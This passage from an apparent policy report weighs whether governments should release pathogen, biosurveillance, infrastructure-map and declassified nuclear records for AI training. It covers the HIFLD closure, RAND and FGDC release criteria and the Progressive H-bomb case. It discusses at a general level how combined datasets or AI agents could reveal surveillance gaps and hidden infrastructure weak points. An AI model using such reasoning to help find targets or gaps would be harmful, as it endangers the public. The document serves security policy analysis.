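The uplift calculation helps to rank these holdings. The case against open release is strongest for unpublished data at BDL-3 and BDL-4, because measurements that only one laboratory holds have no public substitute. It is much weaker for routine new genomes from well-studied families, since one more adds little to the many already public. That judgement could change for a family with few public genomes, where each new one adds more.

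### Would the levels have slowed the COVID-19 response?

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for data on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because sharing data quickly then brings large benefits. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who thinks well of the proposal doubts that this exemption would have worked in January 2020, because the first genome was published openly on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March.

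Much of that laboratory work would probably have been at BDL-3 or BDL-4. To lift the restrictions, an expert panel would have had to decide that an uncertain cluster of cases was serious enough, and that decision might have been needed before the panel had ever met. Even small delays matter early in an outbreak. If infections double every four days, a two-week delay in producing a test means that about 11 times as many people (2^(14/4)) are infected by the time it is available.

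Under controlled access, approved users can still get the data, and an established vaccine company could have had approval to use it in place for years. Pannu's account of the pandemic also suggests that access to data did not hold up vaccines. The virus probably emerged in late November or December 2019, and scientists did not fully sequence it until January. The computational design of the vaccine was then very fast, while clinical trials, regulation and distribution took far longer. A few days' wait for access would have mattered less for vaccines than for diagnostic tests, which laboratories needed immediately and could design largely from the genome.

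The same account strengthens a different objection. Vaccine designers knew which viral protein to target because other scientists had spent years studying the original SARS virus. By 2019 that virus was causing no outbreak, so the exemption would not have applied to new measurements of it, though older published results would have stayed open. The response to the next pandemic will likewise depend on research done between outbreaks, when the restrictions are in force. Approving a wide range of laboratories in advance, including those in poorer countries, would therefore help the response more than a good emergency exemption.

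The exemption also can't be undone, because the measurements that scientists publish during an outbreak remain public after it ends. Those measurements concern a virus now known to be capable of causing a pandemic. The University of Virginia researcher makes the related point that open access matters most when the security case for restriction is strongest.

A better exemption would start automatically, for example when a health ministry reports a cluster of illness from an unfamiliar virus. Genomes and anything needed for diagnostic tests could become public at once, and functional measurements could go to every approved laboratory on the same day. A panel could then take more time to decide whether to publish those measurements too. This would not satisfy someone who thinks the decisive insight may come from an unknown researcher without approval, which does happen in science.

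Sharing of pathogen data between countries is already fragile. RAND's *Rebuilding Trust in Global Biosecurity* (2026) warns that the trust needed to share sequence data quickly is breaking down as rival states decide who receives what. *Community needs for FAIR pathogen data* (van Geest, Thomas-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes persistent barriers to reusing infectious-disease data for public health. The Chinese researcher who released the first SARS-CoV-2 genome did not ask the government for permission. A new permission system could give a government embarrassed by an outbreak a respectable reason to withhold its data, so the rules would need to clearly exempt early genomes.

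### What surveillance programmes hold

Countries usually discover a new disease through sick patients. According to Pannu, doctors test for common infections first and order broader genetic sequencing if a patient is very ill and the usual tests are negative. This works well for familiar viruses but is slow for new ones. A global system collects influenza sequences, but it depends on national laboratories choosing to submit them, and no worldwide system raises an alarm automatically, as radar does for missiles.

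Governments therefore combine several sources of information, and the public can already see part of each.

| Holding | What it shows | Usually public | Usually withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence archives | Which pathogens and variants are circulating | Genomes, with a general date and place | Patient details and exact locations |
| Wastewater tests | Whether infections in a community are rising | Trends for an area or treatment plant | Unprocessed data and detailed sampling plans |
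| Sensor networks | Whether the air may contain a biological agent | The programme's existence and purpose, and some audits | Sensor sites and alarm settings |
| Case records | Who is ill, with what and where | Weekly counts by state or region | Individual records |

GenBank publishes its genomes without restriction, while GISAID, an international database for influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register and accept conditions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes wastewater trends and counts of notifiable diseases. The Department of Homeland Security set up BioWatch in 2003 to monitor the air in large American cities for signs of a biological attack. The department does not publish the locations of the program's sensors.

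Privacy is the first of two reasons these holdings are sensitive. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* warns that pathogen records may include location, outbreak, host or health details that need access control even after names are removed. If a small county has one case of a rare infection, a date and a place may be enough to identify the patient. Individual case records are personal data, and for that reason alone they should not be openly released.

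The second reason is that the data reveal how well detection works. A complete record of which places report, how often, what their tests can detect and what triggers an alarm would show where the system is weak. Much of this risk comes from combining datasets. A sewage dashboard or a list of hospitals that report symptoms may reveal little alone, but someone with both could see which areas no programme covers.

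### Opening or withholding surveillance data

The case for publishing trends is very strong. Hospitals use them to prepare for a surge, parents and employers use them to decide what precautions to take, and outside scientists find errors the agency missed. The National Academies describe methods that combine genome sequences with case information to infer when a disease entered a region and how it spread. These methods would be much less useful if sequence archives deleted the date and place from their records.

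Publication may also discourage an attack. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) summarises a RAND report that treats public-health preparedness as deterrence, because an attacker who expects quick detection and treatment has less to gain. That argument supports announcing that a detection system is good, but not publishing details of its weaknesses.

Secrecy about detection can also protect officials from criticism. Congressional auditors have published critical reports on BioWatch for years, and lawmakers could not have debated its cost without some public information about how well it worked. If an agency could withhold anything that suggested a weakness, the worst-performing programmes would be the easiest to hide. Pannu's remark that current methods are slow to detect new viruses is useful to voters and funders, and an attacker gains almost nothing from it.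 Agencies should release general assessments like this and withhold the specific, current and local details behind them.

Delaying publication protects many government records but works badly for biosurveillance data. Doctors need to know promptly when infections are rising, so a six-month delay would remove most of the benefit. It would also do little against someone looking for gaps in monitoring, because monitoring networks change slowly and a list of sites from last spring is probably still mostly correct. Publishing less geographical detail is usually better. An agency could report one trend for a region with 40 treatment plants, which would tell residents what they need to know without showing which plants take part or how often they test.

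This solution also has a drawback, because a regional average can hide a local outbreak. For ordinary seasonal diseases, local officials have good reason to publish figures for each plant, and many of those figures are already public. The argument for coarser data is stronger for programmes that look for deliberate attacks, because the public gets little everyday benefit from the details.

There is less evidence for this kind of harm than for harm from pathogen data. Researchers have measured what models lose when viral sequences are missing, but there is no comparable experiment on surveillance records, and RAND found no dataset that an attacker would need in its study of federal maps after 2001. Agencies should be reluctant to withdraw dashboards they already publish. They have a better case for withholding sensor locations, alarm settings and test results that show what a system fails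 to detect, because few outsiders could reconstruct these and hardly any beneficial research requires a public copy.

Combined datasets need particular care. The Republic of Agora (2026), a site that republishes policy reports, includes a recommendation to make the CDC the lead agency for combining surveillance data across federal departments. The Genesis Mission's list of data likewise includes environmental and clinical signals that might reveal a biological attack. Combining these sources should help officials notice an outbreak sooner, but the combined record would also show gaps in national coverage that no single source reveals. For that reason, officials could probably classify it as a compilation under section 1.7(e). They could still publish most of the sources.

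### Rules and bills by late 2026

No US, UK or EU rule adopted by late 2026 appears to determine which pathogen data a government may publish, or to restrict that data based on what a model could learn from it. The new rules cover experiments and synthetic DNA orders.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that no single U.S. federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity, and that the only enforceable legal penalties come from the Select Agent Program. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy that ends federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous in specified ways. The policy applies if a scientist plans to create an organism designed on a computer. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), it does not prohibit purely computational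 research, including model development, unless the research involves "an entity of concern". An interagency group will monitor AI in biology. The policy's official summary mentions safeguarding knowledge from high-risk experiments, but adds that the policy is not meant to impede publication.

On 5 November 2026 the White House also published a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, which check both the customer and the sequence. Screening provides some protection if dangerous data get out, because someone would still need to turn a design into physical material, but current screening tools might not recognise every new design.

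Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US screening rules may spread abroad because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. Controls on freely downloadable data don't spread this way, because a country can't use access to its market to enforce standards on publishers who aren't selling anything.

Proposed US legislation would mostly make biological data easier to use. The Web of Biological Data Act, introduced on 11 June 2026, would direct the Secretary of Energy to set up a single entry point where researchers could find biological data, especially data that the federal government manages or funds, according to NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), a summary by a congressional commission on biotechnology. AIP's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), from the American Institute of Physics, lists no action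 on the bill beyond its introduction. Another bill, S. 4069, would direct the government's standards institute to help make biological datasets ready for AI. Better access is compatible with narrow controls, and a single entry point would be a natural place to check who is asking for BDL-2 data. Pannu (2025) recommended in testimony to Congress in December 2025 that the White House science office formalise a targeted framework for biological data controls, but no such framework has followed.

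The UK has funded detection but has made no rule on pathogen data. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a new independent body on 24 October, with £100 million of government funding. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, largely as computing and access to models. The lab will work with the national agencies for human and animal health and the defence laboratory to develop tools that detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. It will need to decide early who may see the surveillance data behind its tools and whether to publish the tools.

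The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require companies to screen certain high-risk products, including benchtop machines that make DNA. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, an Advisory Group on Biosecurity would also monitor emerging risks, including those from AI models in biology. That group could eventually recommend data controls, but the proposal is still some way from becoming law. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European Biotech Directive* reported that in June 2026 the member states' governments agreed their position on a companion directive but only began discussing the Act itself. They were still exchanging working papers on the Act in September.

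Until one of these governments adopts a rule, a public laboratory with unpublished measurements of a human virus will use its funder's conditions and its own release review to decide whether to post them.

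## Infrastructure maps and vulnerability records

The US government has worried about hostile use of infrastructure data for much longer than about hostile use of pathogen data. Congress restricted one set of chemical-plant records in 1999, and agencies have had written criteria for releasing maps since 2005. The criteria work fairly well for a single dataset but are harder to apply to the collections of several hundred that AI programmes tend to assemble.

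### Where things are and how they fail

Some infrastructure records give an asset's type and location, such as a hospital's address or the route of a power line. Others describe how an asset could fail or what would happen if it did, including which systems depend on it, how long its backup power lasts, what faults an inspector found, and how far a gas cloud would spread if its largest tank burst. Anyone can check most locations from a road or a satellite photograph, and the public needs to know many of them. Information about failures usually comes from owners, engineers and inspectors, and outsiders have few other ways to learn it.

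One file often contains both a map and vulnerability records, with coordinates in one column and inspection results in another. Software can also work out vulnerabilities from location data. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced that it had demonstrated LINK, a toolkit that local governments can use to plot their essential structures, record which ones rely on others, and simulate how the loss of one would spread (*DHS S&T Unveils LINK Toolkit to Map Interconnected Local Infrastructure*, 2026). An emergency manager could use the map to find out within minutes which hospitals a wildfire had left without power, but anyone else who had it could find out which single loss would do the most damage.

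DHS expects to release the LINK software in spring 2028. Each local government supplies its own data, so DHS could release the software without publishing any town's completed map.

### The rise and closure of HIFLD Open

The Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data programme (HIFLD) is the best-documented case of a government opening infrastructure data and then closing it again. It began after the September 11 attacks, when emergency exercises showed that agencies were using inconsistent maps. Project Geospatial's *The Rise, Power, and Uncertain Future of America's Open Infrastructure Data* describes a power plant that appeared on one agency's map a mile from where another's showed it. Officials and contractors combined data from many agencies into one consistent set and, at first, mailed it to users on DVDs.

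On 24 February 2016 DHS announced that it had put part of the collection online for everyone as HIFLD Open. The NAPSG Foundation (2016), a non-profit that supports mapping for the emergency services, reported 274 datasets, and AFCEA's *DHS Opens GIS-based Datasets, Facilitates Collaboration* reported 275, about half of the programme's holdings. David Alexander, who ran the DHS mapping office, told a conference that officials had weighed the economic value of opening data against the need to keep some of it secure. DHS had therefore sorted the collection before putting any of it online, and it kept the remaining datasets in a restricted version, HIFLD Secure.

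The portal grew, and by September 2025 the foundation's briefing *Navigating the HIFLD Transition* (2025) counted more than 500 layers, each a map file for one type of feature, such as all hospitals. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Remembrance of Dearly Departed Federal Datasets* counted about 300 datasets. The counts probably differ because many datasets contained several files. The datasets covered transmission lines, mobile phone masts, ports, schools and fire stations, among other things. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, responders compared new satellite images with HIFLD's record of what had stood there before and worked out which buildings the storm had destroyed.

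DHS stopped updating the portal on 26 June 2025 and closed it on 26 August. According to Project Geospatial, the department said that hosting public data for community preparedness and research was no longer a mission priority, and did not cite security as the reason.

Most of the layers are still public, because DHS had collected them from other agencies that continue to publish them. For example, the Energy Information Administration has its own energy atlas, and the Geological Survey maps police and fire stations. DHS released a spreadsheet, the "crosswalk", that links the old layers to their sources. It also moved some layers that had existed only on HIFLD Open, and that anyone could have downloaded a few weeks earlier, to controlled access on HIFLD Secure. Users there need a government identity card or a verified login, plus an approved data use agreement and a federal sponsor.

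Emergency managers mainly lost convenience and consistency. New Orleans had used the portal for data on hospitals, dialysis centres, refineries, railways and group homes, including those in neighbouring parishes, and to check its own records. Oregon's emergency management department had to use the crosswalk to find where each layer covering the state was now hosted, and ask state agencies whether they had better data. Denice Ross of the Federation of American Scientists warned at the briefing that the layers would be "more brittle" without DHS to keep them together, at a time when the agencies that make them were losing staff.

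People outside government lost more from the portal's closure than officials did. Officials can apply for HIFLD Secure, but Public Environmental Data Partners' *Beyond Preservation* notes that non-profits, researchers and academics have no equivalent. The same group's *HIFLD Next* acknowledges that some of the portal's layers, including the one for hospitals, were out of date before it closed.

### Why the data could not be recalled

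Volunteers copied the portal before it closed. *Federal GIS Data Saved and Archived*, by Brown University librarian Frank Donnelly, describes how two people began downloading over the summer and twenty more joined in the autumn to upload the results. Together they archived 415 layers. The archive also holds DHS's crosswalk, in the *HIFLD OPEN GIS Data Index and Crosswalk* (2025). Another volunteer, working separately, copied more than 300 layers in two days. Public Environmental Data Partners then republished over 400 layers with a search page and previews.

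The company SeerAI made another copy, the *HIFLD Archive* (2025). It converted most of the collection to Parquet, a format for processing large amounts of data, and published it under a licence that lets anyone reuse it if they credit the source. An AI developer would probably find this version easier to train on than the government's original.

In November 2026 the archiving group Safeguarding Research/Culture (2026) still described the collection as completely removed from public access, in a post that linked to a page for the data on another site. The public can no longer get the collection from the official portal, but its contents are easier to find in bulk than most federal data.

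DHS was not trying to suppress the layers, so the case doesn't test a determined recall, but such a recall would have met the same obstacles. The portal had been open for nine years, and nobody who downloaded a file had agreed to give it back. Two months' notice gave volunteers time to make a complete copy, but even a sudden closure would have protected only the files that no one had already saved. Governments may keep copies too. Oregon saved a snapshot of the layers that had no other public home, including those that had moved to HIFLD Secure, so that its partners could refer to them.

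The closure ended the updates, which hurts honest users more than attackers. Donnelly expects the archive to serve as a current map for about two years and as a historical record after that. An ambulance dispatcher needs to know that a hospital closed last month. An attacker can usually manage with an older map, because substations and pipelines seldom move, and can visit the site to check.

Withdrawal works better for facts that expire quickly, such as how much of a chemical a plant has in stock today, but agencies have little reason to publish such facts. For facts that change more slowly, an agency should treat the 415 archived layers as permanently public and judge each new release by what it would add to them.

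### Criteria written after the 2001 attacks

After September 11, federal agencies hurriedly pulled maps from their websites with little guidance. The government's mapping and imagery agency, now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, asked RAND how much the published data would help an attacker. The resulting study, *Mapping the Risks* (2004), is still the most systematic attempt to find out.

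The researchers first considered hypothetical attacks on infrastructure, military and cultural sites and listed what an attacker would need to know for each one. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites, identified 465 programmes and offices that published geographic information, and chose 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information. For comparison, they examined more than 300 sources outside the federal government, such as companies, state agencies and universities.

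Fewer than 6 per cent of the 629 datasets (at most 37) looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1 per cent (at most six) were also unique, meaning that the attacker could not easily get the same information elsewhere. The proportion across all federal maps was presumably lower, since the researchers had picked the most worrying datasets they could find.

RAND's explanation is that attackers need only a name and a rough location to choose a target, and these are available almost everywhere. To plan an attack, they need current detail about the inside of the site, its weak points and its security, little of which was public. If they can't learn enough about one site, they can choose another or change their method to suit what they know, so withholding one dataset rarely stops anyone. RAND's main exception for target selection was information that reveals weak points that are not obvious or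 widely known, such as a place where a large network depends on a single link.

The Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates mapping across the government, turned this reasoning into a 14-step procedure in its *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005). The table applies the steps to an invented case, a state water agency's file of 3,000 pumping stations. The file lists each station's coordinates, owner, and the number of hours it can run without mains power.

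| Steps | Question or action | The pumping-station file |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Did the organisation create the data? If not, it follows the creator's instructions. If so, it records its decisions from here on. | The agency made the file, so it decides. |
| 4 | Would the data help someone choose a target or plan an attack? If not, publish (step 7). | The locations would not, on the FGDC's view. The backup hours would. |
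| 5 | Is the information hard to observe and absent from open sources? If not, publish (step 7). | Outsiders cannot look up the backup hours. |
| 6 | Do the security costs outweigh the benefits to society? If not, publish (step 7). | Probably, since few residents need the figure for each station. |
| 8–10 | Could the organisation change the data so that they are safe and still useful? If it has the authority, it does so and returns to step 4. | The agency deletes the column. The remaining file passes at step 4. |
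| 11–13 | If changing the data is not enough, may the organisation restrict them, and who should have access? | The agency does not need these steps for the public version. It must still protect the original. |
| 14 | If nobody has the authority to restrict the data, the organisation cannot safeguard them. | This would apply if state law required the agency to publish the whole file. |

The FGDC says that neither the existence of a facility at a particular place nor its general layout is sensitive. Descriptive columns are more likely to cause trouble than coordinates. The uniqueness question applies to the information rather than the file, so a map may be the only one of its type and still pass because a telephone directory lists the same addresses. Organisations should seek advice from police and emergency agencies, but the FGDC warns that these advisers tend to overestimate the risk and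 overlook other sources of the same information.

The committee also acknowledged that its procedure has limits, since restricting data achieves nothing if another organisation publishes the same facts. It said organisations should not assume that cheap, inaccurate or old data are useless to an adversary, and should never plant false information in a map.

### Laws on energy, private and chemical records

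The guidelines give agencies no legal authority, so an agency that reaches step 11 needs a statute that does. Three federal laws cover the most important failure records.

The main body for energy is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power lines and gas pipelines. It began restricting records after the 2001 attacks and adopted formal rules in 2003. The rules protect specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that could help someone plan an attack, but not information that only gives a facility's general location. In 2015 Congress added stronger protection for electricity by letting the Commission or the Secretary of Energy designate critical electric infrastructure information, which is then exempt from FOIA and from state and local disclosure laws. A designation lasts up to five years, and officials can renew it. Researchers and others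 with a legitimate need can apply for restricted records and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Private companies own most American infrastructure, and they would be reluctant to report its weaknesses to the government if rivals or litigants could then request those reports. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that is not normally public and that an owner voluntarily gives to DHS for security purposes. This information is exempt from FOIA and state disclosure laws, and if the owner submitted it in good faith, others cannot use it directly in civil suits without the owner's written consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year. The Act does not cover the same facts if the government obtains them independently, which limits a company's ability to hide a problem by reporting it.

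An agency that put these submissions into an open training set would break the law. Companies would probably also stop submitting the information, since they do so by choice.

Congress kept chemical-accident information public but restricted how people could collect it. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must file plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), including a worst-case scenario that estimates how far a release would travel and how many people live within that distance. The EPA first intended to put everything online. The FBI and others objected that a searchable national file would let someone rank plants by the number of people at risk. The EPA agreed to keep the scenarios off its website, but anyone could still have requested the whole database under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it.

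Congress closed that route in August 1999, weeks after the first plans arrived, with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. Under rules issued in 2000, anyone can read the scenarios on paper in a federal reading room. Visitors may take notes but not make copies. They may see the scenarios for plants around their home or workplace, plus ten others a month from anywhere in the country.

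Roughly 12,000 facilities file plans. At the limit of ten a month, one reader would need 100 years to see them all. A resident who wants to know about the plant down the road needs only one visit. The limit therefore barely affects most people but makes compiling a national list very slow, although 1,200 readers working together could in principle do it in a month. Keeping the scenarios in reading rooms also keeps them out of AI training sets more reliably than any terms of use, because web crawlers can't reach them there.

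### Does "useful and unique" survive cheap joining?

RAND and the FGDC both tested datasets one at a time. RAND excluded from its study any new information that someone might create by combining sources, though it accepted that attackers might do this. The FGDC called combined data a special challenge and told organisations to run the same procedure on any combined set they made themselves, which does not help with combinations that only outsiders have made.

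Suppose one map layer shows where a type of equipment is and another shows which customers it serves. A reviewer may find at step 4 that neither layer helps an attacker, and publish both without reaching the question of uniqueness. Together, the layers could reveal that one site serves an unusual number of hospitals. Similarly, in 2018 the fitness app Strava's map of users' combined exercise routes accidentally revealed the location of military bases and movements within them. Subramanian and Jain (2026) note in *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* that no single user's track was meant to reveal a base's layout. They also find that most proposed safeguards for language models that analyse maps are still only concepts.

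AI agents' scores for joining and analysing map layers vary widely between tests. *GISclaw* (2026) reports that an agent using only free software completed an average of 97 per cent of the tasks in one set of map-analysis problems. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), which took its tasks from working analysts, the best of six agents fully solved 32.7 per cent. The agents mostly failed by leaving out steps or doing them in the wrong order, a planning weakness that newer models are likely to overcome. The benchmark also counts answers outside a set tolerance as failures, but a roughly right answer may be enough for an attacker.

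The number of combinations no longer offers much protection. The 415 archived layers form 85,905 pairs. If an agent could examine a pair for ten cents, it could examine all of them for about $8,600. Examining the roughly 11.8 million sets of three at the same price would cost some $1.2 million, but an agent with a particular question would skip nearly all of them.

Location maps are now easy to combine, but no combination will contain a guard rota, a floor plan or an inspector's finding. RAND thought that attackers got most of their technical detail from engineering textbooks and experts. A capable model now gives anyone much of that general knowledge, but not the condition of a particular valve. Combining maps mainly affects the exception RAND made for hidden weak points. Finding them used to require a record that named them, but an agent may now be able to infer some of them from ordinary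 map layers.

The "useful and unique" test can survive if agencies apply it to findings instead of files. Let P be everything already public and D the layer that an agency wants to release, and let F be the set of findings useful to an attacker that a capable agent can derive from a body of data. The release adds

G = F(P + D) − F(P)

If G is empty, the agency has no security reason to withhold the layer. The formula already accounts for uniqueness, because a layer with a public substitute adds nothing. If G contains something serious, the agency can look for the column responsible and remove or blur it, as in step 8.

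For most location layers, the test will probably give the same result as RAND's, because the archived HIFLD collection is already part of P. Records of dependence, capacity and backup will fail the test more often than they did in 2004. Agencies that each hold half of a dangerous combination should run the test together and protect the results as they would any other failure record.

Removing names and coordinates solves this problem for a map but not for a training set. An agency might hold 50,000 inspection reports, stripped of every place name, that link each structure's design, age and maintenance history to the way it eventually failed. The reports would pass at step 4 because the FGDC's questions concern specific targets and the reports identify none. A model trained on them might learn to predict which designs fail and how, and a user could then apply it to any site whose type and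 age are public. Engineers could put such a model to good use, so the agency would do better to let them train it under controlled access than to publish the reports, unless a trial showed that models using public engineering texts could already make the same predictions.

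## Nuclear, intelligence and personal records

US law already forbids publishing warhead drawings, spies' names and tax returns, so officials rarely have to debate releasing them. The harder decisions concern material just outside those laws, such as old declassified nuclear papers, unclassified travel and spending records that relate to intelligence work, and personal files with the names removed. Federal programmes are already preparing some of this material for AI.

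### Secret from the moment it exists

Nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it is created, while most other government secrets start as ordinary information that an official then decides to classify. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* uses the Atomic Energy Act's definition, which covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Officials can remove information from this category, but they don't need to add it. A paper on weapon design becomes Restricted Data when someone writes it, whether at Los Alamos or in a university library, so lawyers call such information "born secret".

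Under the U.S. Code, officials can remove information from the Restricted Data category only if they judge that publishing it would pose no undue risk to the common defence and security. If the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the Pentagon must agree, and the President settles any dispute. The Pentagon and the Department of Energy can also move military information into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name, and can later return weapon-design information to Restricted Data. Ordinary classified records come up for declassification after 25 years, but Restricted Data does not, so a weapon report from 1952 stays secret until somebody decides otherwise.

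A nuclear document with no markings may be secret without anyone having noticed, whereas in most fields a document is unclassified unless an official has classified it.

### The Progressive case

The best-known test of this doctrine came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used interviews and public sources to write an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The Department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data, offered to help rewrite them, and sued when the editors refused. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), district judge Robert Warren barred publication of the technical parts while the case continued.

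Warren found that some of the article's concepts appeared nowhere in the public literature. Others were scattered across public sources, but no source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. He also gave weight to the skill Morland needed to recognise which facts mattered and guess the rest correctly.

As an example of what a skilled reader can do, Warren cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph. If a blast wave has radius R at time t after the explosion, in air of density ρ, its energy is roughly

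E ≈ ρR⁵ / t²

The published photographs had the time and a scale printed on them. One showed a fireball about 140 metres in radius after 0.025 seconds. Together with the density of air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, these measurements give an energy of about 1.0 × 10¹⁴ joules, equal to some 25,000 tonnes of TNT. The true figure, which was secret when the Army released the pictures, was close to that.

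Warren accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement" and that only a country with a large industrial base could use the article. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build the bomb sooner. When the magazine argued that the information was easy to obtain, Warren replied that only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test.

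He based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which a later court or legislature could repair, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. The same asymmetry applies to open release.

Weighing speech against annihilation, however, would seem to justify almost any restriction unless the judge also estimates how much publication would change the odds. Warren did find that the article could materially shorten some countries' path to the weapon, but he had only conflicting sworn statements as evidence. One physicist swore that any competent colleague could work out the same design from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors.

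A researcher then found two reports with detailed design information, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter in which Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, set out a design he had deduced from public sources. The government gave up the case. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeals on 1 October, and the magazine published the article in November. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* lists the case as one of the few in American history in which a court stopped a publication in advance. No appeals court ever ruled on whether "born secret" can bind a private person who has only used public information.

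The lawsuit itself revealed information. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government had tacitly confirmed in its sworn statements that Morland's design was broadly right, which nobody could have learned from public sources. An agency that publicly fights over a document, or hurriedly withdraws one, shows readers that the document is worth examining.

Much of Warren's reasoning depended on how rare Morland's skill was, and AI models may now make that skill common. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model's explanation of how to build a nuclear weapon could well be Restricted Data, even if the model had combined only public sources. They note that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976, and that the government classified his work. If anyone can soon get such help from a model,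 they suggest, governments should perhaps put more effort into the later stages of building a weapon than into controlling information. Warren's point about industrial capacity supports them, since producing plutonium is much harder than copying a file. But this doesn't mean a government should publish the information it still controls.

### Digitising eight decades of nuclear records

One of the Genesis Mission's original 26 challenges is to convert the government's historical nuclear records into data that AI can use. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes an archive covering more than 80 years of classified experiments and weapon tests, together with unclassified nuclear science. Much of it exists only as handwritten notes, printed reports and photographs. The Department plans to use software to read the pages, reconstruct three-dimensional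 shapes from drawings, and link the results to the outcomes of past tests. Staff would process the most valuable records first and keep everything in a secure central archive with access controls for each classification level.

The plan promises more transparency about nuclear stewardship but does not propose to publish the archive. The clearest recent investment, however, is in secure computing. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon, for information classified up to Secret Restricted Data. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* recommends keeping the most sensitive information inside the laboratories, because every additional partner gives hackers another way in.

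The case for the project is strong because paper and film decay, and the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, so old results are very hard to replace. In *Scientific American*'s *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, Herbert Lin of Stanford University said of the archive as a whole, "No doubt there's interesting stuff in there they haven't found". The same is probably true of its unclassified part, which is why open release is dangerous.

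Different reviewers declassified those papers over several decades, usually one document at a time. One report might give the distance from an explosion to an instrument, another the instrument's settings and a third its reading. Each could be harmless alone, but together they might reveal a yield that is still secret, much as Taylor's photograph did. Few people ever had all the relevant boxes open at once, but a single program can read every page once the pages are searchable.

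Digitisation could also add sensitive information that the original papers lack. A label linking an old, unclassified drawing to the outcome of a test contains classified knowledge. If the archive's staff marked certain unclassified papers as high priority for processing and the marks survived into a public copy, outsiders could see which papers weapon designers still consider useful. A public version would therefore need to start from the unclassified originals, without any labels or rankings from the secure archive.

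Some declassified papers should have stayed classified. Around 2000 the Energy Department began rechecking records that the National Archives had already opened to the public, and it reported to Congress the classified nuclear pages it found.

| Report | Public pages checked | Classified nuclear pages found | Rate per 10,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated report | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 3.0 |
| November 2005 | more than 150,000 | 115 | up to 7.7 |
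| August 2006 | more than 465,000 | 736 | up to 15.8 |

In the largest of these checks, the Department of Energy found 339 pages of Restricted Data and 854 of Formerly Restricted Data. Aftergood (2006), writing for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) about the 2005 report, noted that the errors most often involved the locations of old weapon storage depots, though some pages contained design information. FAS published the August 2006 figures later that year. The checkers may have chosen riskier collections for some reports, so the rates are only a rough guide. Even at the lowest rate, a public archive of 10 million scanned pages would contain about 3,000 that should be secret.

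Staff could take those pages back off the shelves, but they could not remove them from datasets people had already downloaded. An agency should therefore review old declassified papers again before putting them online for training. It should also use a capable model to search the whole proposed release for facts that are still secret. The agency would have to run that test on a classified system, even though every input is unclassified, because a successful answer would be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it.

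A bad release could help a country build a nuclear weapon sooner, which would mainly harm people living near that country and, in the worst case, everyone. Design information loses little of its sensitivity with age, because a design that worked in 1955 would still work, and an early, simple one may suit a beginner better than a modern one. Facts about past deployments become less sensitive over time. The location of a depot that closed in 1970 interests mostly historians, although it may embarrass an ally that never admitted to hosting the weapons. Most old papers on reactor safety, radiation and health, and contaminated land could be released after a new review, and the public has strong reasons to want them.

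### Unclassified records that expose intelligence work

Intelligence agencies protect their sources (the people and systems that supply information), their methods and their targets. Other departments hold unclassified records that can reveal all three, and often don't realize it.

An image can reveal the capability of the camera that took it. In August 2019 President Trump tweeted a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad. Amateur satellite trackers used the angle and shadows to identify the American spy satellite that had taken it, and estimated how much detail the satellite could capture. Commercial satellites had also photographed the damage, so the damage itself was not much of a secret.

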